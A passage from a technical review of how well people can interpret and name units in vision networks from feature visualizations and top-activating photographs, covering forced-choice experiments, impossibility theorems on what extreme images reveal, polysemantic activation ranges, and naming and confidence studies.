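| Workers with photographs, mixed references or blurred photographs | 66 ± 3% to 67 ± 5% |
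| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63 ± 1% |
| Rule: cover the plainer region | 63% |

People did significantly better with every kind of reference than with none, and no kind helped significantly more than another. If synthetic images isolated causes in a way that people could use, they should have helped more than photographs, and they did not. The margins of error still allow a true difference of around six points in either direction, almost as large as the whole benefit of having references.

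The formula used earlier to correct for elimination implies that participants understood the unit in $(0.67 - 0.60)/0.40 \approx 18\%$ of trials, compared with 57% for photographs in the task with two different query photographs.

Careless workers do not explain the result. The two experts, who knew the task as well as anyone could, scored only one to six points higher. Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the earlier comparison on the same platform with 260 workers, who were right 84 ± 3% of the time with photographs and 65 ± 3% with synthetic images, so testing workers recruited this way could reveal a large difference between the two kinds of image. The photographs' 19-point lead disappeared once both query images came from one photograph, which fits the suspicion that matching and elimination had produced some of it. But the new task was also harder, which leaves less room for any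 difference to show.

### Guessing from the photograph alone

People scored 60% without having seen anything about the unit, so the query photographs themselves must contain some clue to the answer. Zimmermann and colleagues tested several simple rules that might explain this. One was to pick the version whose square hid less of the most prominent object, as judged by three of the researchers for each of the 180 photographs. Where they could not identify a main object, the analysis used a random choice instead. Another rule was to pick the version whose square covered the plainer region, such as a patch of blue sky, based on how much the pixels under each square varied. Both rules scored 63%, only about four points below people with reference images.

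The figure for the main object is an average over the three researchers' separate answers. When Zimmermann and colleagues used the majority vote instead, the rule was right in 70 ± 2% of trials, more often than any group of workers. Random choices affected 58 of the 180 trials. If about half of those came out right, the rule would have been right in roughly 80% of the other 122. This suggests that when a photograph has an obvious main object, relying on that object usually gives the right answer.

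Guessing that a unit responds to the main object fails when it responds to something beside that object, and those are the units an auditor looking for shortcuts wants to find. An annotator could do well on a test like this one while getting most of the spurious cues wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues did not report separate scores for units that respond to the background, so we can't tell from their averages how well people do on those units.

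The pattern of individual answers also suggests that people leaned on what stood out in the photograph. Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of trials on which two participants gave the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and one means complete agreement. The averages reached 0.40 at most. For two people who choose left and right equally often, a kappa of 0.40 means giving the same answer in 70% of trials.

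Participants' choices agreed most with another of the rules, which used a model of where people look to choose the version whose square hid the less eye-catching region. Participants who saw synthetic images agreed relatively little with one another. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people use photographs more consistently because photographs are more familiar. Low agreement is itself a problem for an audit, since two annotators who disagree about which part of a picture matters are unlikely to give the unit the same name.

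### Hard units and large squares

Scores also varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. For most of the 18 units, people scored close to chance or a little above it, and for one unit in the second of the nine layers they scored clearly below it. They did very well on a unit in the eighth layer that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, which was easy to spot in both the reference and the query images. The choice of unit usually mattered more than the kind of reference image. An auditor who tests annotators on only a handful of units could therefore get a very high or very low score, depending on which units were used.

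Some trials hardly had an answer to find. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated how much the position of the square mattered, relative to the activation of the uncovered photograph:

$$\Delta = \frac{a(x_{p_{\text{high}}}) - a(x_{p_{\text{low}}})}{a(x)}$$

$\Delta$ varied widely, even though all the photographs were among those that activated the unit most strongly. A small $\Delta$ means that the unit responds almost equally wherever the square is, which might happen when a texture fills the whole image. Accuracy tended to rise with $\Delta$, so people probably do better than 67% when one part of the image clearly matters.

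The square limits what the experiment can show about names. In many photographs, a square of this size placed over a dog's eye would also hide much of its face, so people thinking "eye" or "face" would make the same choice. Moving the square could distinguish buildings from sky, because they are in different places, but no patch of any size can separate a cloud from its fluffy texture. The experiment therefore tests whether people can find the place that matters, which is only part of what Olah and colleagues claimed. Synthetic images may still help an annotator decide between "cloud" and "fluffy texture".

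Participants in the experiment also did not write down names. Someone who would have called the snout unit "dog" can still choose correctly when the other option covers the lawn. The scores support the narrower conclusion that people often cannot tell which region of a new photograph drives the unit after studying nine images of any of these kinds. People need to know at least that much to give a name that singles out one cue among several.

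Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that using squares of only one size limits precision, and they suggest trying other alterations, units and networks. They did check that the covered photographs were not too unusual for the network to process normally. In 97.8% of cases, the network's five most likely classes for the covered photograph overlapped with those for the original.

### Later tests

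The MACO experiment by Fel and colleagues closely repeated the one by Zimmermann and colleagues, but with class outputs from three other networks. In the pilot that placed the squares as Zimmermann and colleagues had, people scored 83% without references. With the same placement, they scored only 60% for the units inside Inception V1. The difference makes sense, because the part of a photograph that matters most to the output "peacock" is nearly always the peacock.

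Both experiments suggest that the older synthetic images gave a small benefit of about the same size. In the main experiment, the improvement over no references was not statistically significant, but the coefficients that Fel and colleagues report imply that the older images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.3. In the other experiment, the rise from 60% to 67% was significant and multiplied the odds by about 1.35.

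Görgün and colleagues ran a similar test with 42 people and a ResNet-50. For nine units inside the network, they report that people were correct 95.2% of the time with VITAL images, 88.9% with MACO images and 87.3% with the older kind. They report no group that worked without reference images. Given the 83% in the pilot by Fel and colleagues, such a group might have scored nearly as well, even though these scores are far above 67%.

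*Feature Accentuation* (2024) tries to combine the strengths of photographs and synthesis by starting the optimization from the very photograph that needs explaining. With $x_0$ as that photograph and $f_\ell$ as the activations in an early layer, the method maximizes

$$a(x) - \lambda\,\lVert f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x_0)\rVert$$

so that the image changes mostly where a change strengthens the feature. The human test used photographs that activated a feature strongly but that the network represented quite differently from the feature's top examples. Participants then chose between two new photographs, both similar to the one explained, of which only one activated the feature strongly. They were right 50.3% of the time with no explanation, 55.9% with the top photographs and 58.4% with the edited image, with standard errors of about five points. The edited image was the best explanation for 22 features,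 no explanation was best for 17, and the photographs were best for 14. The lead over photographs is small compared with the uncertainty, and even the best score is not far above guessing. When the alternatives are closely matched, people seem to get little help from either kind of image.

Colin and colleagues asked people to click on the place in a new photograph where a feature was active, instead of choosing between two alternatives. They scored each click against a heatmap, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is the feature's strongest point, and scores for the six models ranged from 71 to 86. People can evidently find the right area fairly often when they have photographs, heatmaps and a synthetic image to study together. Like a square, a click marks a place in the picture without showing which property of that place the feature responds to.

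## What the strongest images leave undetermined

An annotator can interpret a unit's strongest images perfectly and still know little about how the unit responds to other images. Nearly all the photographs a model processes in use fall between the extremes of a unit's activation range, so a name that is accurate only for the strongest images is of limited use to an auditor.

### Two units with the same best image

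Let $x$ be the share of a picture that grass covers, from 0 to 1, and imagine two units with the activations

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = x^9$$

If one unit's activation is the fraction of a picture covered by grass, and a second unit's is that fraction raised to the ninth power, both units give 0, their lowest activation, for a picture with no grass and 1, their highest, for a picture of nothing but grass. Their strongest and weakest images are the same, so an annotator would call both units "grass". But for a picture that is 80% grass, the first unit gives 0.80 and the second gives $0.8^9 \approx 0.13$. The second unit reaches half its maximum only when grass covers about 93% of the picture.

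The name is right for both units, but the difference between them would matter in an audit. Suppose a classifier gives one of them a positive weight for the class "cow". A photograph that is half grass would get half of the largest possible boost towards "cow" if it is the first unit, but only about 0.2% of it if it is the second. An auditor who has seen only the extremes can't tell whether the classifier relies on grass in ordinary farm photographs or only in pictures of empty meadows.

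### What the extremes can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues proved that this difficulty is general. They treat an image as a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and a unit as a function $f$ that turns each image into an activation between 0 and 1. They also assume that feature visualization works perfectly. It finds the images with the lowest and highest activation, and reports both activations:

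$$\Phi(f) = (x_{\min},\; x_{\max},\; f_{\min},\; f_{\max})$$

Geirhos and colleagues use the term decoder, $D$, for any rule, however complex, that turns these four things into predictions about all other images. They measure its error at the image where the prediction is worst, written $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$.

One decoder is always available: predict the value halfway between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ for every image. Proposition 1 states that its error is never more than half the unit's range:

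$$\lVert f - D(\Phi(f))\rVert_\infty \le \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

This decoder ignores what the pictures show, so it involves no understanding of the unit. By Theorem 1, however, no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder and every unit $f$, there is another possible unit $f'$ with the same visualization for which

$$\lVert f' - D(\Phi(f'))\rVert_\infty \ge \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

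The proof uses two functions with the same extreme points. One stays at its minimum until halfway between $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$, then rises linearly. The other starts rising immediately and reaches its maximum by the halfway point. Both functions have the same visualization, so the decoder must predict the same value for both at the halfway point, and that value must be wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

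Theorem 2 concerns an easier question, whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the range, and let $\mathbf{1}$ equal one when the statement in its subscript is true and zero otherwise. For every decoder and every unit $f$, there is again a unit $f'$ with the same visualization for which

$$\big\lVert \mathbf{1}_{f' > m} - \mathbf{1}_{D(\Phi(f')) > m}\big\rVert_\infty \ge \mathbf{1}_{f_{\max}\neq f_{\min}}$$

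So unless the unit gives the same activation for every image, the decoder is wrong for at least one image. For example, an annotator could answer "closer to the maximum" or "closer to the minimum" for the picture that is 80% grass, but either answer is wrong for one of the two grass units.

Geirhos and colleagues considered increasingly strong assumptions about the unit, because knowing more about it might help. The table shows whether the extremes are enough for reliable prediction under each assumption.

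| What the user knows about the unit | Can predict the activation, exactly or approximately | Can predict whether it is closer to the maximum or minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimize its average error | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit $L$ | No | Only for small $L$ |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No |
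| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No | No |
| It is a straight-line function of several inputs | No | No |
| It is a straight-line function of one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Both grass units always rise and are convex, so knowing either property would not tell them apart. Convexity narrows the possibilities somewhat, lowering the worst-case error that Geirhos and colleagues prove unavoidable from half the range to a quarter.

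The row about slopes is somewhat relevant to audits that use robust models. If the slope limit $L$ is barely high enough for the activation to rise from its minimum to its maximum, the values in between are tightly constrained. Geirhos and colleagues note that a lower limit goes with greater robustness. But their impossibility result still applies whenever $L$ is at least twice the average slope between the two extreme images, so a robust model avoids it only if its $L$ is lower than that.

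Even if a unit's activation is a linear function of several inputs, its strongest and weakest images may not show which input it responds to, as with the photograph of a bird on a branch. Suppose one unit's activation equals the amount of feathers in a picture and another's equals the amount of branch. A picture full of both gives each unit its maximum, and a picture with neither gives each its minimum.

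Showing the annotator several different images does not remove the problem in general. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share five or ten local maxima and still behave very differently near those maxima. They say their results also apply, for the same reason, to the photographs that activate a unit most strongly.

### How far the theorems reach

A "No" in the table means that for almost every unit, there is another possible unit that has the same visualization and that the decoder gets wrong. Nobody has shown that this other unit exists in any trained network. A decoder could be right about every unit in a particular model without contradicting the theorems.

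The theorems also concern the worst image among all possible arrangements of pixels. Most of these look like static, and an auditor has no reason to care about a wrong prediction for static. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that no theorem could show the decoder to be wrong for every image, since a continuous function takes every value between its minimum and maximum.

These limits explain how the theorems can be true even though people in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues did far better than chance with synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues note that the participants had an easier task than the one in Theorem 2, because the experimenters chose query images from the two ends of the range. They add that the way people interpret synthetic images may happen to work for these units but would fail for other units with the same visualizations. They know of no way for an observer to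 tell in advance which kind of unit it is.

It is not known whether training produces many of the awkward units. Geirhos and colleagues argue that a network could easily learn the very simple functions in their proofs, but concede that the training data may make those functions more or less likely. The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee that a name is right, but only experiments can show how often annotators go wrong in practice.

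Geirhos and colleagues tested one link between the theory and human performance. If simpler functions are easier to understand from their extremes, people should do better with units that are closer to linear. They used 84 Inception V1 units that had human scores from the nine-model comparison. For each unit, they started from the 20 photographs that activated it most strongly, ran the usual optimization for 512 steps, and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction from one step to the next. Units with smaller changes at the beginning tended to have better human scores (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.001). The correlation weakened when they included later steps, and a second measure, based on how far the optimization strayed from a straight path, showed no relationship (0.02, p = 0.86). They call the evidence very preliminary, which seems right.

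### A check on an ordinary network

The theorems do not settle whether visualizations mislead in networks that weren't designed to make them do so. Geirhos and colleagues examined this in an ordinary Inception V1. They reasoned that if a synthetic image of a cat explains how the network handles photographs of cats, both should activate similar units throughout the network. They used the output units because each stands for a known class, so it is clear what its visualization should show.

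They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualizations for each by the method of Olah and colleagues, and left out any photographs that the network misclassified. At each layer they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for pairs of images. They then rescaled the results so that

$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

where $\rho_{\text{vis}}$ is the average correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same class, $\rho_{\text{same}}$ the average between two photographs of the same class, and $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ the average between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that a cat visualization resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another. A score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

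The score was roughly 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third, as expected near the output that the optimization was trying to activate. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues warn that similar activations in late layers can still come from different paths through the earlier ones.

A reviewer asked whether the visualizations scored badly only because they look unlike the network's training images. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections. One was a newer set of photographs of the ImageNet classes, on which standard models are roughly 10 to 15% less accurate, and the other contained only objects that belong to no ImageNet class. In all but the last few layers, the activations for photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than to those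 for visualizations. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore too small to explain the visualizations' low scores.

A good visualization might also score below 1 because it omits the background. Photographs of cows resemble one another partly because they share pasture and sky. An image that showed only what matters to the "cow" unit would leave out the pasture, so it would correlate less with cow photographs. Geirhos and colleagues likewise accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in simple features such as textures. But the score was still about 0 in some of the middle layers, which Olah and colleagues describe as responding to parts of objects. A useful picture of a cow should at least share some parts with photographs of cows, which should raise its score above 0.

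The check covers only one network, one visualization method and ten class outputs, so it gives little direct evidence about units deep inside a network. Even a good score would not be enough reason to trust a visualization. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a network trained on photographs in which all the cows stand on grass, with a unit that responds only to the grass. A realistic synthetic image of cows on grass would pass the check and still mislead the annotator about the shortcut. The photographs that activate the unit most strongly could mislead the annotator in the same way, and they pass automatically because they are photographs.

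Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. An annotator might guess from a synthetic image that a unit responds to grass, but should not count a second synthetic image with grass in it as proof. The researchers advise always using other evidence, including photographs, alongside the synthetic images. They also showed that someone with access to a model can alter its visualizations while barely changing its behaviour on photographs, and concluded that outside auditors should not rely on feature visualizations.

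They suggest two ways to get better visualizations: stop searching for maximum activation, or build networks that we know more about in advance. Görgün and colleagues took the first approach with VITAL, which imitates the activations that photographs produce in several layers. VITAL images should therefore do better on a check of this kind partly because of how they are made, so a good score would be weaker evidence for VITAL than for a method that wasn't designed to match those activations.

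### Predicting less extreme photographs

Asking people about images that activate a unit less strongly is the most direct way to test how far their understanding extends. In the nine-model study, Zimmermann and colleagues first made the task as easy as they could. For each unit, they reserved the 180 photographs in ImageNet's training set that activated it most strongly as possible references, and took the strongly activating query images from the next 20. They chose the weakly activating images in the same way, starting from the photographs that activated the unit least.

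They then ran a harder version of the task with units from two models, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on captioned images. The reference images still came from the extremes, but the strongly activating query image now came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the weakly activating one was also less extreme. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99 in 100 photographs do.

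With photographs as references, accuracy fell sharply at the first of these steps and kept falling as the query images became less extreme. With synthetic references, accuracy was close to chance at the 99th percentile. Zimmermann and colleagues did not try synthetic references at the harder levels because scores with them had been fairly low even in the easy version. They concluded that people's understanding of a unit's overall behaviour is quite limited.

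Almost every unit's score fell with each harder version of the task, but its score in the easy version was a poor guide to how much it would lose. An auditor therefore can't avoid the problem by keeping only the units that people understood well from extreme images. Zimmermann and colleagues meant to use the same 80 units at every level but by mistake did so for only 63. The decline was much the same among those 63.

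They describe the 99th percentile as only slightly harder, but that depends on how one measures difficulty. ImageNet's training set has about 1.28 million photographs, so roughly 12,800 lie above the 99th percentile. The original query images ranked between 181st and 200th, so the first step moved more than sixty times further down the ranking, although it stayed within the top 1%.

Part of the fall may also have little to do with how well people understood the units. When the query images are less extreme, participants may find it harder to rule one out by its resemblance to the weakly activating references. Colin and colleagues measured how much elimination helps only with the easy query images. The two query images also have closer activations in the harder versions, so someone who has correctly decided on "grass" may have to choose between a picture with a fair amount of grass and one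 with slightly less, and may choose wrongly.

### Whether weaker activations mean the same thing

Zimmermann and colleagues considered a different objection, that the harder task might be unfair. If a unit's activations formed several clusters, each corresponding to a different behaviour, the reference images could come from one cluster and the query images from another. Participants would then have no chance to learn the behaviour they were tested on. Zimmermann and colleagues replied that the activations form a single peak that tapers off smoothly. The photographs that activate the unit most strongly and those that activate it somewhat less belong to the same peak, so the researchers expected the unit to behave similarly for both.

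This answers the objection only in part. They looked at the distributions for 15 units of GoogLeNet, whereas the harder tasks used two versions of ResNet-50. A single peak can also hide two different behaviours. Suppose that a unit responds to two equally common kinds of image, and that its activations for each kind follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The combined distribution has a single peak as long as the averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ satisfy

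$$|\mu_1 - \mu_2| \le 2\sigma$$

When the averages are exactly $2\sigma$ apart, 84% of each kind of image falls on its own side of the midpoint. Most of the stronger images would then show one thing and most of the weaker images another, with no gap in the distribution to reveal this difference.

Some evidence suggests that trained networks contain units like this. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each unit's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest. They used photographs in which people had labelled the objects and regions. For each range, they searched for the combination of three labels that best matched the places where the unit's activation fell in that range. One unit in a ResNet-18 matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

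Researchers inspected 128 randomly chosen units and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated things when all five activation ranges were considered. An earlier study that considered only the highest activations put the share at 31%. Other units changed more gradually. One responded to streets in every range, but in increasingly specific settings as the activation rose, so a name based on its strongest images would be too narrow for the images that activated it less.

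The 85% is a rough figure. La Rosa and colleagues call the judgment subjective, and the labels fitted the activations loosely. They measured fit as the area where label and activation overlap, divided by the total area the two cover together. The average was 0.27 in the weakest activation range and 0.09 in the strongest.

Some weak activations may not represent any specific concept. In the weakest range, 93% of units got vague labels such as "black or blue or grey", and La Rosa and colleagues found similar labels when they ran their method on untrained networks. Units hardly ever got such labels in the middle range and never did in the two strongest, so the problem of unrelated concepts extends beyond activations close to zero.

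*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models. When a neuron responded to several concepts, its activations for each concept usually centred on a different value, with limited overlap between concepts.

If many vision units behave this way, the harder tasks were somewhat unfair to the participants, who could not have learned about the weaker range from their reference images. An annotator who names a unit from its strongest images has the same disadvantage. If those images show only windmills, the annotator will write "windmill", and the auditor will learn about the closets only by looking at lower-ranked images.

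## Collecting names and measuring overconfidence

People can pick the right photograph or click on the right spot without describing the feature in words, but an audit requires a description. Researchers have run forced-choice tests more often than they have collected written names. Two older collections show how much people agree when they name a unit, and the 2026 study by Colin and colleagues also recorded how confident participants felt.

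### Names from synthetic images alone

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, asked paid volunteers to name units of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For each unit, the researchers made 100 synthetic images using a second network trained to produce realistic pictures, and showed them together in a grid. Five or six volunteers looked at each of 3,299 grids and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. If so, they gave it a simple name, such as "fish" rather than "goldfish". If the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, the right answer was "no".

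Gale and colleagues then compared the names for units where at least 80% of people had answered "yes". The margins in the table are one standard error.

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Names that agreed with one another | Names that matched the strongest photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 21.7% | 4.3% | 89.5 ± 5.7% | 34.1 ± 14.4% |
| Hidden layer after it | 21.0% | 3.1% | 80.4 ± 4.1% | 23.3 ± 5.9% |
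| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 96.5 ± 0.4% | 95.4 ± 0.6% |

Annotators agreed on names for the output units, and those names nearly always fitted the unit's class. They also agreed on names for the few hidden units that seemed to show an object, but those names usually did not fit the class of the photograph that activated the unit most. Agreement between annotators is therefore weak evidence that a name is right.

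The mismatch doesn't prove that the names were wrong. One photograph is a poor summary of a unit, and ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, so even a correct name would fail this check if the unit responded to something in the background. The 4.3% is also only about 11 units. The low "yes" rates don't mean that the other hidden units were impossible to name, because a unit for stripes or for the colour red counted as a "no".

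Photographs can also suggest a misleading name. For one hidden unit, 59 of the 60 photographs with the highest activations showed monarch butterflies, and an annotator who saw only those would surely write "monarch butterfly". But Gale and colleagues found that 72 of the 1,241 monarch photographs did not activate the unit at all. At the threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the photographs above it showed something else. That figure is high partly because only about one photograph in 580 showed a monarch, so even a fairly selective unit would produce mostly false alarms. Still, the name fits the photographs that activate the unit most strongly far better than it fits those that activate it less.

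### Three people, three names

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues collected names on a much larger scale to train MILAN, a system that names units automatically (*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, 2022). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the 15 photographs that activated a unit most, with the most active regions highlighted, and wrote one sentence summarizing what the regions showed. Three people described each of about 20,000 units from seven models, taking about 30 seconds per unit.

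Sometimes the three agreed closely. For one unit they wrote "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". But for another they wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". An auditor studying a classifier's "snake" class would call that unit core if given the name "brown snakes", but would probably call it spurious if given "chains, poles and animals".

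Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement with BERTScore, which compares two texts by how similarly a language model represents their words. The averages for the seven models ranged from 0.17 to 0.27. These numbers are hard to interpret on their own, since *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) gives an average BERTScore of 0.85 for names from the same collection, probably because the scores were scaled differently. Scores can also be low when people agree. Two people described one unit as "objects that are in pairs" and "two of the same object next to each other", which share hardly any words but mean almost the same thing.

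The 2024 paper also compares several automatic naming methods by how closely their output resembled human names, using 103 units of a ResNet-152 for which at least two of the three human names were similar. Giving every unit the same name, "depictions", beat all the methods on average. Measured with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the word's similarity to the human names was 0.786, and the human names' similarity to one another was 0.788. Measured with MPNet, a model for comparing sentences, the figures were 0.25 and 0.12. A vague word is moderately similar to almost any name, so it can score higher on measures of this kind than a specific name that differs from the others.

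The same weakness may have raised MILAN's scores. On four classifiers, its descriptions scored between 0.31 and 0.38 against the human names, higher than the human names scored against one another. Its descriptions averaged 2.7 words, while most of the human names had four or five, and short, general phrases are less likely to score badly when three people disagree. Alternatively, MILAN may have been a better annotator than the average worker.

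### Six models, with confidence ratings

Neither collection recorded how sure people were. Colin and colleagues recorded this in their study of six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned to predict class labels. The other four are foundation models, which developers train for general use and adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with captions. All four are about the size of ViT-B.

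Colin and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of each model and a linear classifier on top of the model. They chose one photograph at random from each of 559 broad categories and, for each photograph, took the three features that contributed most to the classifier's answer. They estimated each feature's contribution by multiplying its activation by the slope of the class score with respect to that activation. They left out features that were active on more than 10% of image patches. This gave between 545 and 1,305 distinct features per model. Selecting features this way suits an audit because annotators spend their time on features that appear to affect the classifier's answer.

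About 440 people took part through the recruitment site Prolific. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the practice trials and all the attention checks and finished in a normal amount of time. On each trial, participants studied the feature's MACO image, nine photographs and heatmaps. Some then clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph, while others wrote a one-sentence description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The instructions said that the feature could be a colour, a shape, a texture or something abstract, and need not be the main object, so people could give names that Gale and colleagues would not have counted.

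The naming task used about 300 features per model, spread evenly from those people had located badly to those they had located well. It produced 4,470 names for analysis, roughly two and a half per feature.

### How the answers were scored

For a click, let $p$ be the share of the heatmap's pixels with lower values than the clicked spot, and $p_\mu$ the same share for a spot with the average value. The score is

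$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2ex] \dfrac12 + \dfrac{p-p_\mu}{2(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A click on the hottest point scores 1, and a click on a spot of average heat scores 0.5. A click on a spot hotter than 90% of the picture scores 0.9 if half the picture is below average. The same click scores only 0.75 if the feature is active in a small area and 80% of the picture is below average, because the participant has to click within a smaller area to score well.

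Colin and colleagues call 0.5 chance, but random clicking would not always average 0.5. It would make all values of $p$ equally likely, so the average score would be $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. Participants scored much higher than both. However, the study had no group that clicked without seeing the panel, so some of the participants' success may come from clicking on the main object, which had worked well in the tests with covered photographs.

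The study has two measures for the written names. Plausibility is how well a name fits the feature's strongest photographs. Colin and colleagues cut a square of 96 × 96 pixels around the most active point in each of the nine photographs, and used CLIP to turn both the name $d$ and the crops $c_i$ into vectors:

$$P(d) = \frac19\sum_{i=1}^{9} \cos\big(t(d),\, v(c_i)\big)$$

Here $t$ and $v$ are CLIP's text and image encoders, and the cosine is higher when their output vectors point in more similar directions. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. Names paired with crops for a different feature averaged 0.19, which serves as the chance level.

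Agreement is how similar people's names for the same feature are to one another. If $n$ people named a feature and $m$ is MPNet's encoder, then

$$A = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(m(d_i),\, m(d_j)\big)$$

Two people who both write "animal" agree perfectly, even if the word gives little information about the feature. A name can score well on either measure without any evidence from the model itself.

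### High confidence in DINOv2

The table gives the median for pointing, plausibility and agreement, and the average for confidence. The pointing scores are multiplied by 100.

| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
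| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored significantly below ViT-B on pointing and naming. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 came last on pointing and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Colin and colleagues conclude that a model can seem easier to understand than it is. They note that other researchers have used DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable features.

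Confidence was weakly related to the quality of the names, with a rank correlation of 0.34 for plausibility and 0.30 for agreement. Colin and colleagues do not specify whether they calculated these across models, features or single names. Calculating the correlations across the six models in the table gives 0.26 and −0.20, so the published figures were probably calculated across features or names. If so, confidence accounts for about 12% of the variation in the names' plausibility ranks ($0.34^2 \approx 0.12$).

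Noise could be hiding a stronger relationship. When two measurements are unreliable, the correlation between them shrinks to roughly

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are their reliabilities, from 0 to 1. If both were 0.5, a true correlation of 0.68 would appear as 0.34. The study does not give these reliabilities, but ratings by paid workers can be quite noisy. In an experiment in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, workers rated four descriptions of a unit's strongest photographs and then picked the best one. In about 27% of 3,000 responses, the description they picked was not among those they had rated highest.

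The finding about DINOv2 also depends partly on the scoring method. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps made by another method, SigLIP came last on pointing and DINOv2 second to last. When they used six other models in place of CLIP to score plausibility, DINOv2 ranked from third to fifth. It never overtook the two models trained on labels in these plausibility rankings, and ViT-B stayed clearly ahead of it on pointing. The comparison between DINOv2 and ViT-B is therefore the most convincing evidence of misplaced confidence, since people felt about equally sure of both models' features but located ViT-B's far better.

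The mismatch between confidence and plausibility also comes mostly from one model. Among the other five, the two rankings are fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.7. People were least confident about SigLIP, and the names they gave its features were the least plausible. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results give no reason to think that people's confidence is generally misleading.

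### What the scores can and cannot support

A low plausibility score doesn't necessarily mean that a name is wrong. DINOv2's median score of 0.259 is 0.069 above chance, compared with 0.084 above chance for ViT-S, the best model. People's names for DINOv2's features were therefore somewhat worse than those for ViT-S, but far better than names picked at random. These scores don't measure the share of names that were wrong, which Colin and colleagues don't publish. They do show examples of features that people named confidently but inaccurately, and of others that people named well but felt unsure about.

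CLIP compares a name with everything in the crop, which may include more than the feature. For an image 224 pixels wide, the crop covers about 18% of it, close to the size of the square in the experiment with covered photographs. If a crop shows a cougar behind wires, "cougar" and "wires" may both score well, even though only one names the feature. Colin and colleagues used crops instead of full photographs to reward more specific names. For example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312 on the full photographs, but on the crops the longer name scored 0.290 and the shorter one 0.261. Cropping helps when the competing cues are in different places, but less when they are side by side.

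Using CLIP as a judge may also favor CLIP's own features, since it is one of the six models being compared. When the CLIP version from the main analysis was the judge, CLIP's features had the most plausible names among the foundation models. When the judge was BLIP, another model that compares images and text, CLIP fell behind both DINO models. All seven judges ranked the two models trained on labels above the four foundation models, so that result is much more reliable than the order among the foundation models. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that an outside model brings its own biases and cannot establish whether a name captures the feature. They used one because the vision models under study can't be used to check a written description reliably.

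Every participant saw the synthetic images alongside photographs and heatmaps, so the study cannot show whether synthetic images make people overconfident. The forced-choice tests by Borowski and colleagues and Zimmermann and colleagues tested synthetic images and photographs separately. Photographs helped people more and also made them more confident. This is evidence against the general claim that attractive pictures mislead people, but someone who is rightly confident in a choice may still give the feature the wrong name.

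Colin and colleagues also tested whether the features themselves were stable. They trained a second sparse autoencoder for each model from a different random starting point and found matches for 84% of DINOv2's features but only 50% of CLIP's. Restricting the pointing results to matched features changed each model's score by at most 3.3 points, so unstable features do not explain the main results. However, many features that an auditor has carefully named might not reappear if someone repeated the analysis.

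### Which features are easier to name

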